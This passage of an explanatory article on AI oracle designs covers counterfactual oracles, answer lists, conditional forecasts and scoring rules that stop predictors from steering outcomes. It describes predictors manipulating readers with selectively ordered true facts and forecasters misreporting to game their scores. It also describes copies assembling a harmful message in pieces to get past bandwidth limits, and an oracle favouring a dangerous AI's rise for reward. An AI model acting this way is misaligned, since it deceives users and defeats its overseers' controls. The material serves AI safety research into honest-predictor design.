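One of the 26 companies shows what this could lead to. It makes 6 if nobody publishes a prediction. Suppose that readers respond to a single published forecast as they did in the experiment. The first predictor learns from the profit that follows the second one's forecast, and the second learns from the profit that follows the first one's. If both predict the average of the profits they see, they settle at about 10.4, close to the self-fulfilling value of 10.5. Together, the two predictors recreate the loop that the design was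 meant to remove, even though each firm followed the design correctly.

The firms could avoid this by using the same random draw, so that all their answers on a question disappear together. But this would require competitors to coordinate, and they may not know about each other. Independent draws would rarely have the same effect. If three firms each erase 1 per cent of their answers independently, then when one firm erases an answer, both rivals will have erased theirs only one time in 10,000.

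Capable predictors might influence one another even without shared training data. Suppose one forecasts share prices and another forecasts crop yields, and each predicts what would happen if its own answer were blank but the other's were not. Each has to work out the other's answer, which depends on the same reasoning in reverse. Their forecasts could then support each other even if neither predictor considers its own influence. One suggested remedy is for each predictor to assume that every system reasoning as it does also gives a blank answer. This would require defining which computations count as the same reasoning, which may be hard to do formally.

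### Whether the answer describes the wrong world

Heitzig's objection is more basic. People who ask a question and read the answer know when they ask that the answer will not stay hidden. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, he argues, the counterfactual answer, which assumes that nobody reads it, "describes the wrong world".

The examples so far show how much the two worlds can differ. In each row, the predictor correctly states what would happen if nobody read its answer, but people then read it.

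| Question | Outcome if nobody reads the answer | Outcome after people read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will the bank suffer a run? | 20% risk | 15.8% risk |
| What profit will company 20 make? | 6 | 7.8 |
| Will a high-risk patient return to hospital? | 80% risk | 20% risk |
| Will there be a large outbreak? | Certain | Prevented |
| Will a patient with a fast-growing tumour survive six months? | 40% chance | 20% chance |

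Heitzig's objection is strong in the bank and company examples. A depositor who has just read the newspaper wants to know the risk now that everyone else has read it too, and an investor wants to know the profit the company will actually make. The published figure is wrong for both of them, and they cannot correct it without knowing the reaction function.

In the hospital and outbreak examples, decision-makers need a prediction of what will happen if nobody reads the answer. The nurses have to know who will return to hospital unless somebody visits, and health officials have to know what will happen if they do nothing. Holtman says more generally that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. Ordinary accuracy scores penalise such warnings, but a counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads. If it predicts that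 an outbreak is certain and officials prevent the outbreak by imposing distancing, the false prediction doesn't lower its score.

The tumour example lies between these cases. If doctors treat everyone when they have no forecast, the counterfactual oracle announces a 40 per cent chance of survival. With a treatment threshold of 30 per cent, patients then receive radiotherapy. The ordinary quadratic score favoured a forecast of 20 per cent, which left them untreated. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the 40 per cent forecast is accurate for treated patients but still leads doctors to withhold a treatment that works. The design removes the predictor's incentive to give the deadlier forecast, but readers can still cause harm if they misunderstand what the forecast assumes. A label such as "survival if doctors treat as they did before" would help more here than a change to the scoring.

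Heitzig's own proposal, in which the oracle reports a set of probabilities, also keeps the probability for the case where nobody reads the answer. Under certain conditions, the set is an interval with that probability at one end.

### Counterfactual questions in the Scientist AI

Heitzig attributes the idea of asking only about deleted or ineffective answers to two papers connected with the Scientist AI, a proposed system whose central component only estimates probabilities. Neither paper fits that description well. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives upper limits on the probability that a proposed action causes harm, so that a safety check can reject dangerous actions. Its argument does not depend on whether anyone reads the estimate. The deleted-answer question appears in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025),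 which suggests asking for a probability on the assumption that the output has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it at once. That assumption may describe situations unlike any in the training data, so the proposal also includes a second instance of the system to check for harm.

The other paper Heitzig cites, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), uses a different counterfactual. It cites the counterfactual oracle as a precedent, but proposes asking during training how likely an event would be "if you were to output q", for many values of q. For the newspaper, this means asking how likely a run would be if it announced 10, 30 or 90 per cent. The correct answers are 10, 24.6 and 90 per cent respectively, which are values of the reaction function f. A counterfactual oracle would give only one answer, 20 per cent, which is the risk if depositors read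 nothing.

Heitzig's objection does not apply to these questions, since each answer describes a world in which depositors have read a particular forecast. But the answers are harder to learn from experience, because the newspaper publishes at most one figure for each bank each week and never sees what would have happened if it had published a different one. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such counterfactuals accurately an open problem.

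## Limiting the reader to a short list of answers

A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose each answer from a short list that people approved in advance. This limit is a safeguard, because the oracle is scored on answers that people read. A counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length because it is scored only on answers that nobody reads.

### Many true ways to report the same risk

A predictor that writes a report has far more ways to influence its readers than one that gives a number. Suppose the newspaper's AI knows ten true and relevant facts about the bank, such as its losses on property loans and the state guarantee on small deposits. It can include or omit each fact, which gives 1,024 selections, and it can arrange all ten in 3,628,800 orders. Depositors may stay calm if the report opens with the guarantee but start a run if it opens with the losses, even though both versions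 are equally accurate.

Checking these reports for errors would not reveal the difference. The reaction function now depends on the whole text as well as the number in it, so a predictor that accounts for its influence can search the accurate reports for the one that makes the outcome most predictable.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI-written text can persuade people. The preprint, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, an AI model or a human tried to change each participant's view of a British policy, without revealing which it was. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included world championship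 debaters, who prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

In the first two experiments, the AI models moved attitudes 13.9 points further than a conversation about a neutral topic did. The debaters did worse, even after practising against the AI that had beaten them:

| Persuader | Words per message | Average delay in replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
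| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points smaller |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points smaller |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points smaller |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Limiting it to human length and speed cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Participants largely failed to notice false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

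The effects on attitudes faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The researchers had also told the models to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation. The study therefore measures how much text can influence people, but not how often a predictor would use that influence. It also suggests a word limit alone is a weak safeguard, since the restricted AI still moved attitudes by about ten points.

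### Choosing from a list

Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, an early version of *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, treats the message that would get the predictor released as a secret key. Nobody knows how long that message is, but an answer that carries too little information cannot contain it. The design works as follows:

1. The user writes a list L of permitted answers, short enough to check one by one.
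2. The predictor chooses one answer, o, from the list.
3. The user reads the answer and may act on it.
4. On a set date, the user rewards the predictor according to what happened. The reward covers that one answer, and the predictor has nothing further to gain or lose.

For example, L could be a list of companies, with the predictor naming the one whose shares will do best this year. If r(o) is the rank of the named company at the end of the year and |L| is the number of companies, a suitable reward is

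R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

With eleven companies, naming the best performer scores 1, naming the third-best scores 0.8 and naming the worst scores 0. A user who cares mainly about finding the best performer could use 1/r(o) as the score instead, which gives the third-best only 1/3.

The form of the question matters as much as its subject because it determines how many answers are possible. Asking for the best of ten companies allows ten answers, but asking for a ranking of all ten allows 3,628,800. The system should also release its answer at a fixed time, because the length of a delay could carry information.

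In Armstrong's simulation of self-fulfilling answers, a learner that could announce only whole numbers never found the cheating answer near 2.5. In about half of 1,000 runs it settled on −2, which was correct on average. In the rest it settled on −3, after which the outcome was always −4. The two answers had the same average squared error, because −3 was always off by one and the outcomes after −2 varied around −2. The list excluded the cheating answer only because that answer lay between two whole numbers, and the learner would have found it if it had been at 2.

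### When announcing an answer makes it the best one

People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers before the outcome is settled, so an answer can still bring about the outcome it names. Armstrong therefore recommends questions that are "top answer preserving". The top answer is the o in L with the highest E(R(o) | φ), the expected reward for o when no answer is given (φ). A question is top answer preserving if the same o also has the highest E(R(o) | o), the expected reward for o once the oracle has announced it.

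The question "Which of these ten towns will have the most rain next month?" passes, because no announcement affects the rain. A question about shares may fail. Suppose the list has two companies, and the predictor earns 1 if the one it names gives the better return. Without an announcement, the larger company should return 6 per cent and the smaller one 5 per cent. Investors buy whichever company the predictor names, which adds 1 percentage point to the larger company's return or 10 to the smaller one's. Either company should therefore give the better return if the predictor names it.

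| Company named | Expected return, larger company | Expected return, smaller company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6% | 5% |
| Larger | 7% | 5% |
| Smaller | 6% | 15% |

Returns are uncertain, and a 9-point lead is more likely to hold than a 2-point lead, so the predictor names the smaller company. If the larger company's expected return had been 30 per cent, the question would have passed despite the predictor's influence, because the smaller company's expected return would still have been much lower even if the predictor had named it.

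Armstrong trained a small network to pick the most profitable company from 14 of 26 fictional companies. Each company normally earned about 1 less than the one before it, but naming an even-numbered company raised its profit by 10 and naming an odd-numbered one lowered it by 10. For example, company 1 would normally earn 9 more than company 10. Naming company 1 would leave it 1 behind, while naming company 10 would put company 10 ahead by 1. To score well, the network had to learn which companies its answer would help. It named the most profitable company less often than a network whose answers had no effect.

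Shortening the list doesn't solve this problem, because two answers are enough for the AI to steer the outcome, even when each is harmless as a piece of text. Suppose the newspaper allows its AI to announce only a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent risk of a run. Either answer would be accurate if announced, and both score equally, so the AI's choice determines how likely the run is. If the only permitted answers are that a run is certain or impossible, the first scores higher, so the AI does best by starting a run.

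In a 2019 post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, and one commenter raised a more alarming version of this objection. The commenter imagined a list of possible policies, one of which would stop a dangerous AI from arising. If that AI would give the predictor the highest possible reward, the predictor does best by recommending a different policy. The predictor must be able to foresee such a reward, but it doesn't need to write a persuasive message.

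Economic theory also suggests that a small vocabulary reduces steering but doesn't eliminate it. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study a sender who can use only k different messages. In one of their examples, a loan officer reports to a credit committee using a fixed set of grades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35 per cent of borrowers have stable cash flow, 25 per cent are growing fast and 40 per cent are weak. The first two groups suit different loans, and the committee approves a loan only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the borrower suits it. The officer wants as many approvals as possible.

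With two grades, an honest officer would mark the stable borrowers for approval and the rest for rejection, so 35 per cent would get loans. The officer can raise this to 43.75 per cent by adding unsuitable borrowers to the first grade until the committee is only just sure enough to approve it. With three grades, honest grading would get 60 per cent approved, and the same method raises this to 75 per cent. Removing a grade therefore reduces the officer's gain from steering to 8.75 percentage points, down from 15.

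Aybas and Turkel prove that going from k messages to k + 1 can increase the sender's payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1) of its value with k messages. Going from two messages to three could triple the payoff, but going from 32 to 33 adds at most 6.5 per cent. Trimming a long list slightly therefore does little to limit such a sender. Their model assumes that the reader knows the sender's rule for choosing messages, but most people who consult a predictor don't know its rule.

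### Asking which research to fund

Some useful questions fit the design well. Armstrong imagines a user who has a list of a thousand research projects and wants to know which is most likely to succeed. The user funds the project the predictor names and, for comparison, another chosen at random from the list. After a year, the user compares the two and rewards the predictor if the project it named did better.

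If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected reward for naming a project is its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. Naming a project that would beat nine rivals in ten earns 0.9 on average. "Better" can mean whatever the user decides at the end of the year, so the predictor only has to predict the user's verdict, and nobody has to define good research in advance.

That verdict is a human judgement, so a predictor could score well by influencing the judge. A recommendation could also help a project by attracting talented staff or more donations. The user can reduce both effects by not telling the research teams or the judges which project the predictor named. The two projects then receive the same money and publicity, so the comparison depends mostly on their merits.

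### Why each answer needs its own score

Limiting a predictor's reward to one question prevents it from sending a long message in pieces. An answer chosen from 32 options carries five bits, since five binary digits can number all 32. Over a hundred such questions, a predictor could send 500 bits, enough for about 60 characters of ordinary text. If it maximizes its total reward, it can use an early answer as the first part of a message that increases its reward later. Armstrong concludes that the design offers no safety if the limit on the reward fails completely.

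The same problem arises when a user splits a long list between two predictors. Suppose a ten-bit answer, which can identify any one of 1,024 projects, would carry too much information to be safe. The user sorts the projects into 32 groups of 32 and asks one predictor for the best group and another for the best project within it. Each answer carries only five bits, but together they carry the ten bits that the user wanted to avoid. If the user scores both predictors only after funding the chosen project, each can gain by supplying its half of a harmful message.

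In Armstrong's example, one of a hundred doors hides a prize and the others hide traps. Two predictors each give one digit of the door's number. A harmful message takes six bits, which requires 64 possible answers. Each predictor has only ten, too few to send the message alone, but together they have a hundred, which is enough. They don't need to communicate, because the first can leave the message half finished if it predicts that the second will complete it.

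The solution is to score the first answer before asking the second question. If there were ten doors with ten more behind each, a sign behind the correct first door could confirm the first answer, and the user would reward that predictor before asking about the next door. A research funder could test the chosen group by comparing a random project from it with a random project from another group, but would have to wait a year between the two questions. Once the first predictor has its reward, nothing in the second answer can benefit it. The second predictor has only its own five bits and no partial message to complete.

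This argument assumes that each predictor pursues only its own reward for the current question, and training may not produce such a system. In the comments on Armstrong's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected to the inference that a trained model will not manipulate because manipulation earns no reward. He wanted an argument that training would find a model that doesn't manipulate. Evan Hubinger added that a predictor that pursues its copies' rewards could look almost identical in training to one that pursues only its own.

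Hubinger considered subtracting the average loss on other questions from the loss on each answer, so that predictors could not all gain by cooperating. But the subtracted amount does not depend on the answer that training is adjusting, so gradient descent would make the same changes as before. The new score would not make a short-sighted predictor any more likely.

Armstrong suggests asking questions with one clearly best answer when the predictor gives only a little weight to later rewards. If the best answer earns 1 and the next best earns 0.9, a dishonest answer loses at least 0.1. A predictor that values later rewards at a hundredth of present ones would need to gain more than 10 units later to make up for that loss. When two answers are nearly tied, the predictor can choose between them for other reasons and lose almost no reward.

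### What a short list costs, and answers that readers can check

The main drawback is that the predictor can recommend only what somebody has already thought of. It cannot propose a new research project, explain its choice or ask what the user meant. Another drawback, in the funding example, is that half of the money goes to a project chosen at random. *Contest* uses a hypothetical list of a million projects, but reading it at one minute per project would take more than eight years of full-time work. Armstrong acknowledges that nobody knows how long a list can safely be. A few bits might be enough to exploit a badly secured computer, whereas persuading a group of sceptics might take a long argument.

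Users can allow longer answers if they accept only those they can check without trusting the predictor. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. The user gives the predictor a mathematical statement, the predictor writes a proof, and a simple program checks every step. The program reports only whether the proof is valid and deletes it before anyone reads it, because the predictor could otherwise choose among many valid proofs for their effect on the reader. The predictor cannot get a false statement accepted, but it can still influence the user by withholding a proof it could have found.

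This works only for questions that the user can state exactly, and knowing that a particular theorem is true may have little practical use. Letting the predictor suggest which theorems to prove would make it more useful, but would also give it more influence over what the user does next. Few forecasts can pass such a check in time. For example, nobody can confirm a forecast of a 10 per cent risk of a bank run this month before the month is over, and by then depositors have already reacted to the forecast.

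## Asking what would follow from each possible decision

Many forecasts change the outcome only because somebody uses them to make a decision. In these cases, the user can ask for a conditional forecast for each option they are considering, which is a prediction of what will happen if they choose it. A cancer patient who learns that she has a 40 per cent chance of surviving with radiotherapy and a 20 per cent chance without it has received two conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues also cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts global temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution.

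In the simplified epidemic described earlier, no single forecast could be correct, because a high one led officials to prevent the outbreak. Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts avoid this problem. The forecaster announces that a large outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Officials impose distancing, and there is no outbreak. Both forecasts are correct because the announcement affected what the officials did, but not what would have followed from either choice.

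### When an announcement cannot change the answer

Let F be the forecast, A the decision and Y the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call the question forecast-invariant if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

The left side is the probability of the outcome, given the decision, when the forecaster announces F. The word "do" marks F as something the forecaster sets. The two sides are equal if the announcement makes no further difference to the outcome once the decision is known. P(Y | A) is then the only correct forecast, and it is the same whatever the forecaster announces.

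Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition is hard to avoid when all anyone knows is a diagram of which things influence which. In that case, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the decision blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. If some route bypasses the decision, the diagram allows cases where the outcome contradicts whatever the forecaster announces.

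Belief can be such a route. A patient who hears that a drug usually works may feel better partly for that reason. In the bank example, a regulator could ask for the risk of a run with and without a state guarantee, but depositors read the forecasts too. If they see a high figure for "no guarantee" and the regulator then offers none, the figure helps cause the run. Including the depositors' behaviour in A would not help, because a forecast of a run given that depositors rush to withdraw their money is true by definition.

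The condition can also fail because the options are too broad. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant, without specifying the dish. If the forecast says they will dislike the meal, they might order something cheap and then dislike it.

Another obstacle is that decision-makers may have information the forecaster lacks. Suppose officials have private hospital data, and impose distancing if either the forecast or the data look alarming. If they impose it after a reassuring forecast, the data must have been alarming. The probability of an outbreak given distancing is then higher after a reassuring forecast than after an alarming one, so it depends on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues assume in their main analysis that no hidden information links the decision to the outcome, and acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

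Where the condition holds, training is also easier. In Hudson's intensive care example, training on a single forecast never settled, because the forecast determined who got extra care. If the predictor gives separate forecasts for patients with and without extra care, the data give 20 and 90 per cent whatever it predicted before. Boeken and colleagues prove that, with enough data, one round of retraining then produces correct forecasts, and further rounds do not change them. This requires the unit to have some chance of choosing each option, since otherwise there would be no data about it.

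### Talking down the better option

The user makes only one of the possible decisions, so the outcome tests only the forecast for that decision. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how a forecaster can exploit this. Their example has two unnamed actions, which could be two drugs. The standard drug cures half of a hospital's patients and the new drug cures a quarter. The hospital uses whichever drug has the better forecast, and pays the forecaster the logarithmic score for that drug's forecast.

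| Forecast for the standard drug | Forecast for the new drug | Drug the hospital uses | Expected score | Patients cured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | Standard | −0.693 | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | New | −0.562 | 25% |

An honest forecaster scores 0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5 = −0.693 on average. One that understates how well the standard drug works scores 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.562, which is higher because the new drug's results are easier to predict. The false forecast doesn't lower the score, because the hospital never uses the standard drug. The hospital therefore can't discover the error, and every forecast it can check is right.

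The intensive care unit faces the same danger. Under the quadratic score, an accurate forecast of 90 per cent mortality scores 0.82 on average, and one of 20 per cent scores 0.68. Hudson notes that the predictor does best by correctly forecasting 90 per cent mortality without extra care and falsely forecasting a higher rate with extra care. The unit then withholds the treatment that would have saved most of these patients.

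A forecaster can also have a reason to steer the decision towards the option it knows most about. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows this for decision markets, which Hanson proposed in 1999. The market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast of each option's result, but cancels all payments on options that the decision-maker rejects.

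In one example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy. Market forecasts put the chance of making a profit at two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If the trader reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the trader instead reports solar honestly but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company has then given up a two-fifths chance of profit for a one-third chance.

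Othman and Sandholm proved that if the user always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can ensure both that a single forecaster is honest about that option and that it has no reason to lie about the others. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, whether or not the user likes them. The restriction to symmetric rules matters for AI because, as Hudson points out, designers who use such rules don't have to specify how much they value every possible outcome, which is difficult.

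Even the forecast that the user tests may be false. Suppose a hospital's standard drug cures 50 per cent of patients and a new drug cures 25 per cent. The hospital prefers the standard drug and switches only if the forecast is 40 per cent or lower for the standard drug and 40 per cent or higher for the new one. This rule comes from an example by Boeken and colleagues, restated here in terms of drugs. If the forecaster falsely announces 40 per cent for both, the hospital switches and the cure rate falls to 25 per cent, but the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.25 if it had been honest.

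Boeken and colleagues generalise this example into an impossibility theorem. It applies to any scoring rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of something predictable can outscore a perfect forecast of something uncertain. All the usual scoring rules have this property. For each such rule, they construct a decision-maker who takes the predictable option only after hearing that wrong forecast, so no such rule can guarantee honest forecasts for every decision-maker, even when the question is forecast-invariant.

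### Choosing at random

A user can restore honesty by sometimes taking an option other than the one that looks best. Chen and colleagues prove that in a decision market every option must have some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. If an option had no chance, a trader would lose nothing by lying about it. The user also has to divide the score by the probability of the chosen option:

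S = s(p_a, o) / R(a),

where a is the option the user took, o is the outcome, s is an ordinary strictly proper score and R(a) is the probability that the user would take a. An option with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times as much when it comes up. On average the probabilities cancel, so the forecaster expects the sum of its scores for all the options, and changing the user's choice gains it nothing.

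Suppose the hospital gives nine patients in ten the drug with the better forecast and one in ten the other. An honest forecaster's expected score is −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. If the forecaster falsely lowers the forecast for the standard drug to 20 per cent, the expected score is −0.916 − 0.562 = −1.479, so lying no longer raises it. Random choice without the division does not remove the incentive to lie. In another example, Boeken and colleagues let the attached hospital choose at random a third of the time but leave the scores unadjusted, and the false forecasts still have a smaller expected error than the honest ones, 0.22 compared with 0.24.

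Chen and colleagues compare the user to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students neglect questions they know are unlikely to be marked. They will treat all questions equally if any question might be marked and rarely marked ones count for proportionately more.

This harms the people who get the worse option. At a rate of one in ten, the hospital's cure rate drops from 50 to 47.5 per cent. Health officials would sometimes have to forgo distancing even when they expected it to prevent an outbreak. A lower rate harms fewer people but makes the payments more erratic, because the score from an option with a one-in-a-thousand chance is multiplied by a thousand. Hudson objects that training would need more and more data as the probabilities shrink. He adds that people often cannot commit to a terrible option at any probability, or say exactly how likely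 they were to choose it.

### Paying the forecaster for good results

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a different payment in 2020, which Boeken and colleagues call the utility score. The user takes the option that looks best according to the forecasts, and the forecaster receives whatever the outcome is worth to the user:

S = U(a, o),

where U is the user's utility for taking option a and getting outcome o. If a cure is worth 1 to the hospital and a failure is worth 0, honest forecasts earn an average of 0.5 and the false ones earn 0.25. The forecaster now wants the hospital to choose the better drug, and no patient has to receive the worse one for the sake of the incentives.

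However, any pair of forecasts that puts the standard drug ahead earns the same 0.5, even 99 per cent for the standard drug and 1 per cent for the new one. The hospital learns which drug is better but not how many patients will recover, which it may need to plan its beds. Chen and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a single expert recommends an option instead of supplying probabilities. They show that, for a broad class of preferences, a suitable payment makes the expert recommend the option the user would most prefer.

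Boeken and colleagues recover the missing probability by adding a small reward for accuracy:

S = U(a, o) + Δ · s(p_a, o).

Both U and s lie between 0 and 1, and Δ must be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two options. The accuracy reward is then too small to make a worse option attractive. In the hospital's case the difference is 0.25, so Δ could be 0.2. With one minus the squared error as the accuracy score, the forecaster expects:

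| Forecast for the standard drug | Forecast for the new drug | Expected payment if Δ = 0.2 | Expected payment if Δ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | 0.650 | 4.250 |
| 90% | 25% | 0.618 | 3.450 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.413 | 4.313 |

With Δ = 0.2, the forecaster does best by being honest. With Δ = 5, the accuracy reward dominates and the forecaster again understates how well the standard drug works. To choose Δ, the user must already know roughly how far apart the options are, which is part of what they wanted the forecaster to find out. If two drugs are nearly equal, the accuracy reward has to be tiny. The forecaster also gains nothing from being accurate about the drug that the hospital rejects.

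Any reward based on utility has a deeper problem for AI systems. Designers turned to predictors partly to avoid building a system that pursues results in the world, but this reward makes results the predictor's objective. The predictor can then exploit any mistake in U. If the hospital counted every patient discharged within a week as cured, the predictor would do best by favouring whichever drug got patients out fastest. Hudson adds that the outcome may change what the user wants, or their ability to report it.

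### Scoring the error without the luck

The second proposal by Boeken and colleagues does not require the user to state what they value. If an event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − f)².

The quadratic score has the same two parts, unpredictability and misreporting. Boeken and colleagues propose penalising only misreporting, so that a forecaster gains nothing by leading the user to a more predictable option.

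The user does not know p but can estimate it from several outcomes that followed the same forecast. If n patients take a drug and a fraction p̂ of them recover, the penalty for that drug is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The subtracted part corrects for chance, so the average penalty is exactly (p − f)² for any n of at least 2. For example, suppose the hospital gives two patients a drug that works half of the time:

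| Patients who recover | Probability | Penalty for a forecast of 50% | Penalty for a forecast of 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 25% | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| One | 50% | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| Both | 25% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.04 |

The average penalty for the wrong forecast is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. Individual penalties vary by far more than this, so a forecaster would learn slowly from small groups, even though the incentive is right on average.

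This method also works for unconditional forecasts, as long as a correct one exists. In the bank example, announcing that a run is certain would bring an average penalty of 0.003, and the three correct announcements would bring none, so the newspaper's AI would no longer gain by exaggerating. But the penalty would not distinguish between the three correct announcements. The newspaper would also need several similar banks whose depositors all reacted to the same forecast, a requirement that a hospital with many similar patients can meet more easily.

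Understating how well the standard drug works also carries an average penalty of zero. The hospital uses the new drug, the forecast of 25 per cent is correct, and nobody tests the forecast of 20 per cent. An honest forecaster has the same average penalty. The method removes the reward for steering, but it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer honesty when the user picks the best-looking option. The hospital would again have to give some patients each drug at random to create a strict incentive for honesty.

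### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson avoids both random choices and statements of utility by asking two or more predictors the same question. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals:

S_i = s(p_i, o) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} s(p_j, o).

Here n is the number of predictors, p_i is predictor i's forecast for the option the user took, o is the outcome and s is a symmetric, strictly proper score. The predictors' scores always add up to zero, so with two predictors, each one's gain is the other's loss. If an option is easy to predict, every predictor's accuracy rises by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the benefit.

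The user also has to follow a rule for combining the forecasts. Hudson calls the main rule "optimistic" in the 2024 version of the paper. The user considers only the most favourable forecast for each option, then takes the option that looks best. The next table applies this rule to the two drugs, using the logarithmic score. Each pair of forecasts lists the standard drug first.

| Predictor's forecasts | Rival's forecasts | Drug the hospital uses | Predictor's expected score |
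| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | Standard | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | New | 0 |
| 50%, 25% | 20%, 25% | Standard | 0.223 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | New | 0 |
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 60% | New | 0.253 |

Suppose both predictors understate the standard drug's chance of success, putting it at 20 per cent. The hospital uses the new drug, and both predictors score zero. Either predictor could do better by reporting the true probability for the standard drug. The hospital would believe the more favourable forecast and use the standard drug, and the accurate predictor would outscore the other by 0.223.

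Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. If both predictors claim that the new drug cures 60 per cent of patients, the hospital uses it. One of them can switch to the true figure of 25 per cent without changing the hospital's choice, because the rival still claims 60 per cent. The honest predictor then gains 0.253.

Hudson's Theorem 2 proves this formally. In an equilibrium, no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts while the others keep theirs, so every predictor's expected score must be zero. With two predictors, for example, one that expected to lose could copy its rival and score zero. But if the predictors have understated the best option or exaggerated a worse one, at least one of them can expect a positive score by being honest. So in every equilibrium, the user takes the option they would prefer if they knew the truth, and every forecast for that option is honest.

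The theorem guarantees less about the options the user rejects. A predictor has no reason to lie about them, but it can make moderate errors without losing anything. A very bad error is risky, because a rival could exaggerate how good that option is until the user took it, and then gain from the difference in accuracy. Users who want accurate forecasts for several options can choose among them at random. Unlike the method proposed by Chen and colleagues, this one lets users exclude any option they would refuse if they knew the truth, so they don't have to risk a catastrophe to keep the predictors honest.

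Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that can produce this result for every consistent set of preferences must have the form above, apart from an added amount that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident and that designers have to build them in.

Long lists of options are manageable. A funder with a thousand research projects could split the list in half, ask for forecasts of what would follow from choosing from each half, keep the better half and repeat. Ten rounds would identify the best project. Hudson also describes a shortcut, in which a separate predictor guesses which project the funder will choose, and the competing predictors then compare that project with all the others as a group. Splitting options finely also reduces the problem of the diner who never specified a dish.

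### Training networks to compete

Hudson tested the scoring method with the small simulated decision-maker described earlier. In that simulation, the predictor had learned to steer the decision-maker when training rewarded influence. The simulation has eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determines the true probabilities of the outcomes. The decision-maker has randomly generated preferences and usually takes actions with high expected value, but it has some chance of taking any action.

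The first experiment compared ordinary training with two forms of competition. In one, the predictor competed against a frozen copy of its current forecasts. In the other, Hudson used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same predictor, which then competed with each other.

With either form of competition, the predictor became more accurate about both the chosen action and all eight actions together. Ordinary training did better only on the chosen action. The decision-maker's benefit rose for longer under competition, and the differences were statistically significant.

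The frozen copy works because the predictor can't raise its expected score by changing the probabilities of the actions. That score is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times the predictor's advantage over the copy on that action. The two sets of forecasts are identical, so every advantage is zero, and the sum is zero whatever the probabilities are. The predictor can improve its score only by making its forecasts more accurate. Hudson notes that the resulting updates are almost the same as those from training in which forecasts cannot affect the decision.

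The second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to steer. The frozen copy reduced steering about as much as removing the reward for influence did. The dropout version reduced it faster and further, and benefited the decision-maker more. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the reward, but not over the frozen copy. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the predictor with the more accurate forecast for an action gains if the decision-maker takes that action.

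The results barely changed when Hudson averaged the forecasts, replaced the logarithmic score with the Brier score, used more than two predictors, trained the model on historical data first, or limited the decision-maker to actions with above-median expected value. The results are encouraging evidence that the method works in training as well as in theory, but the test was easy. The decision-maker tried many actions, so the predictor could rarely give a false forecast about any of them without risk. Training never adjusted the frozen copy, so the copy could not learn to cooperate with the predictor. Hudson proposes testing more complex environments with real data next.

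### When the predictors disagree or cooperate

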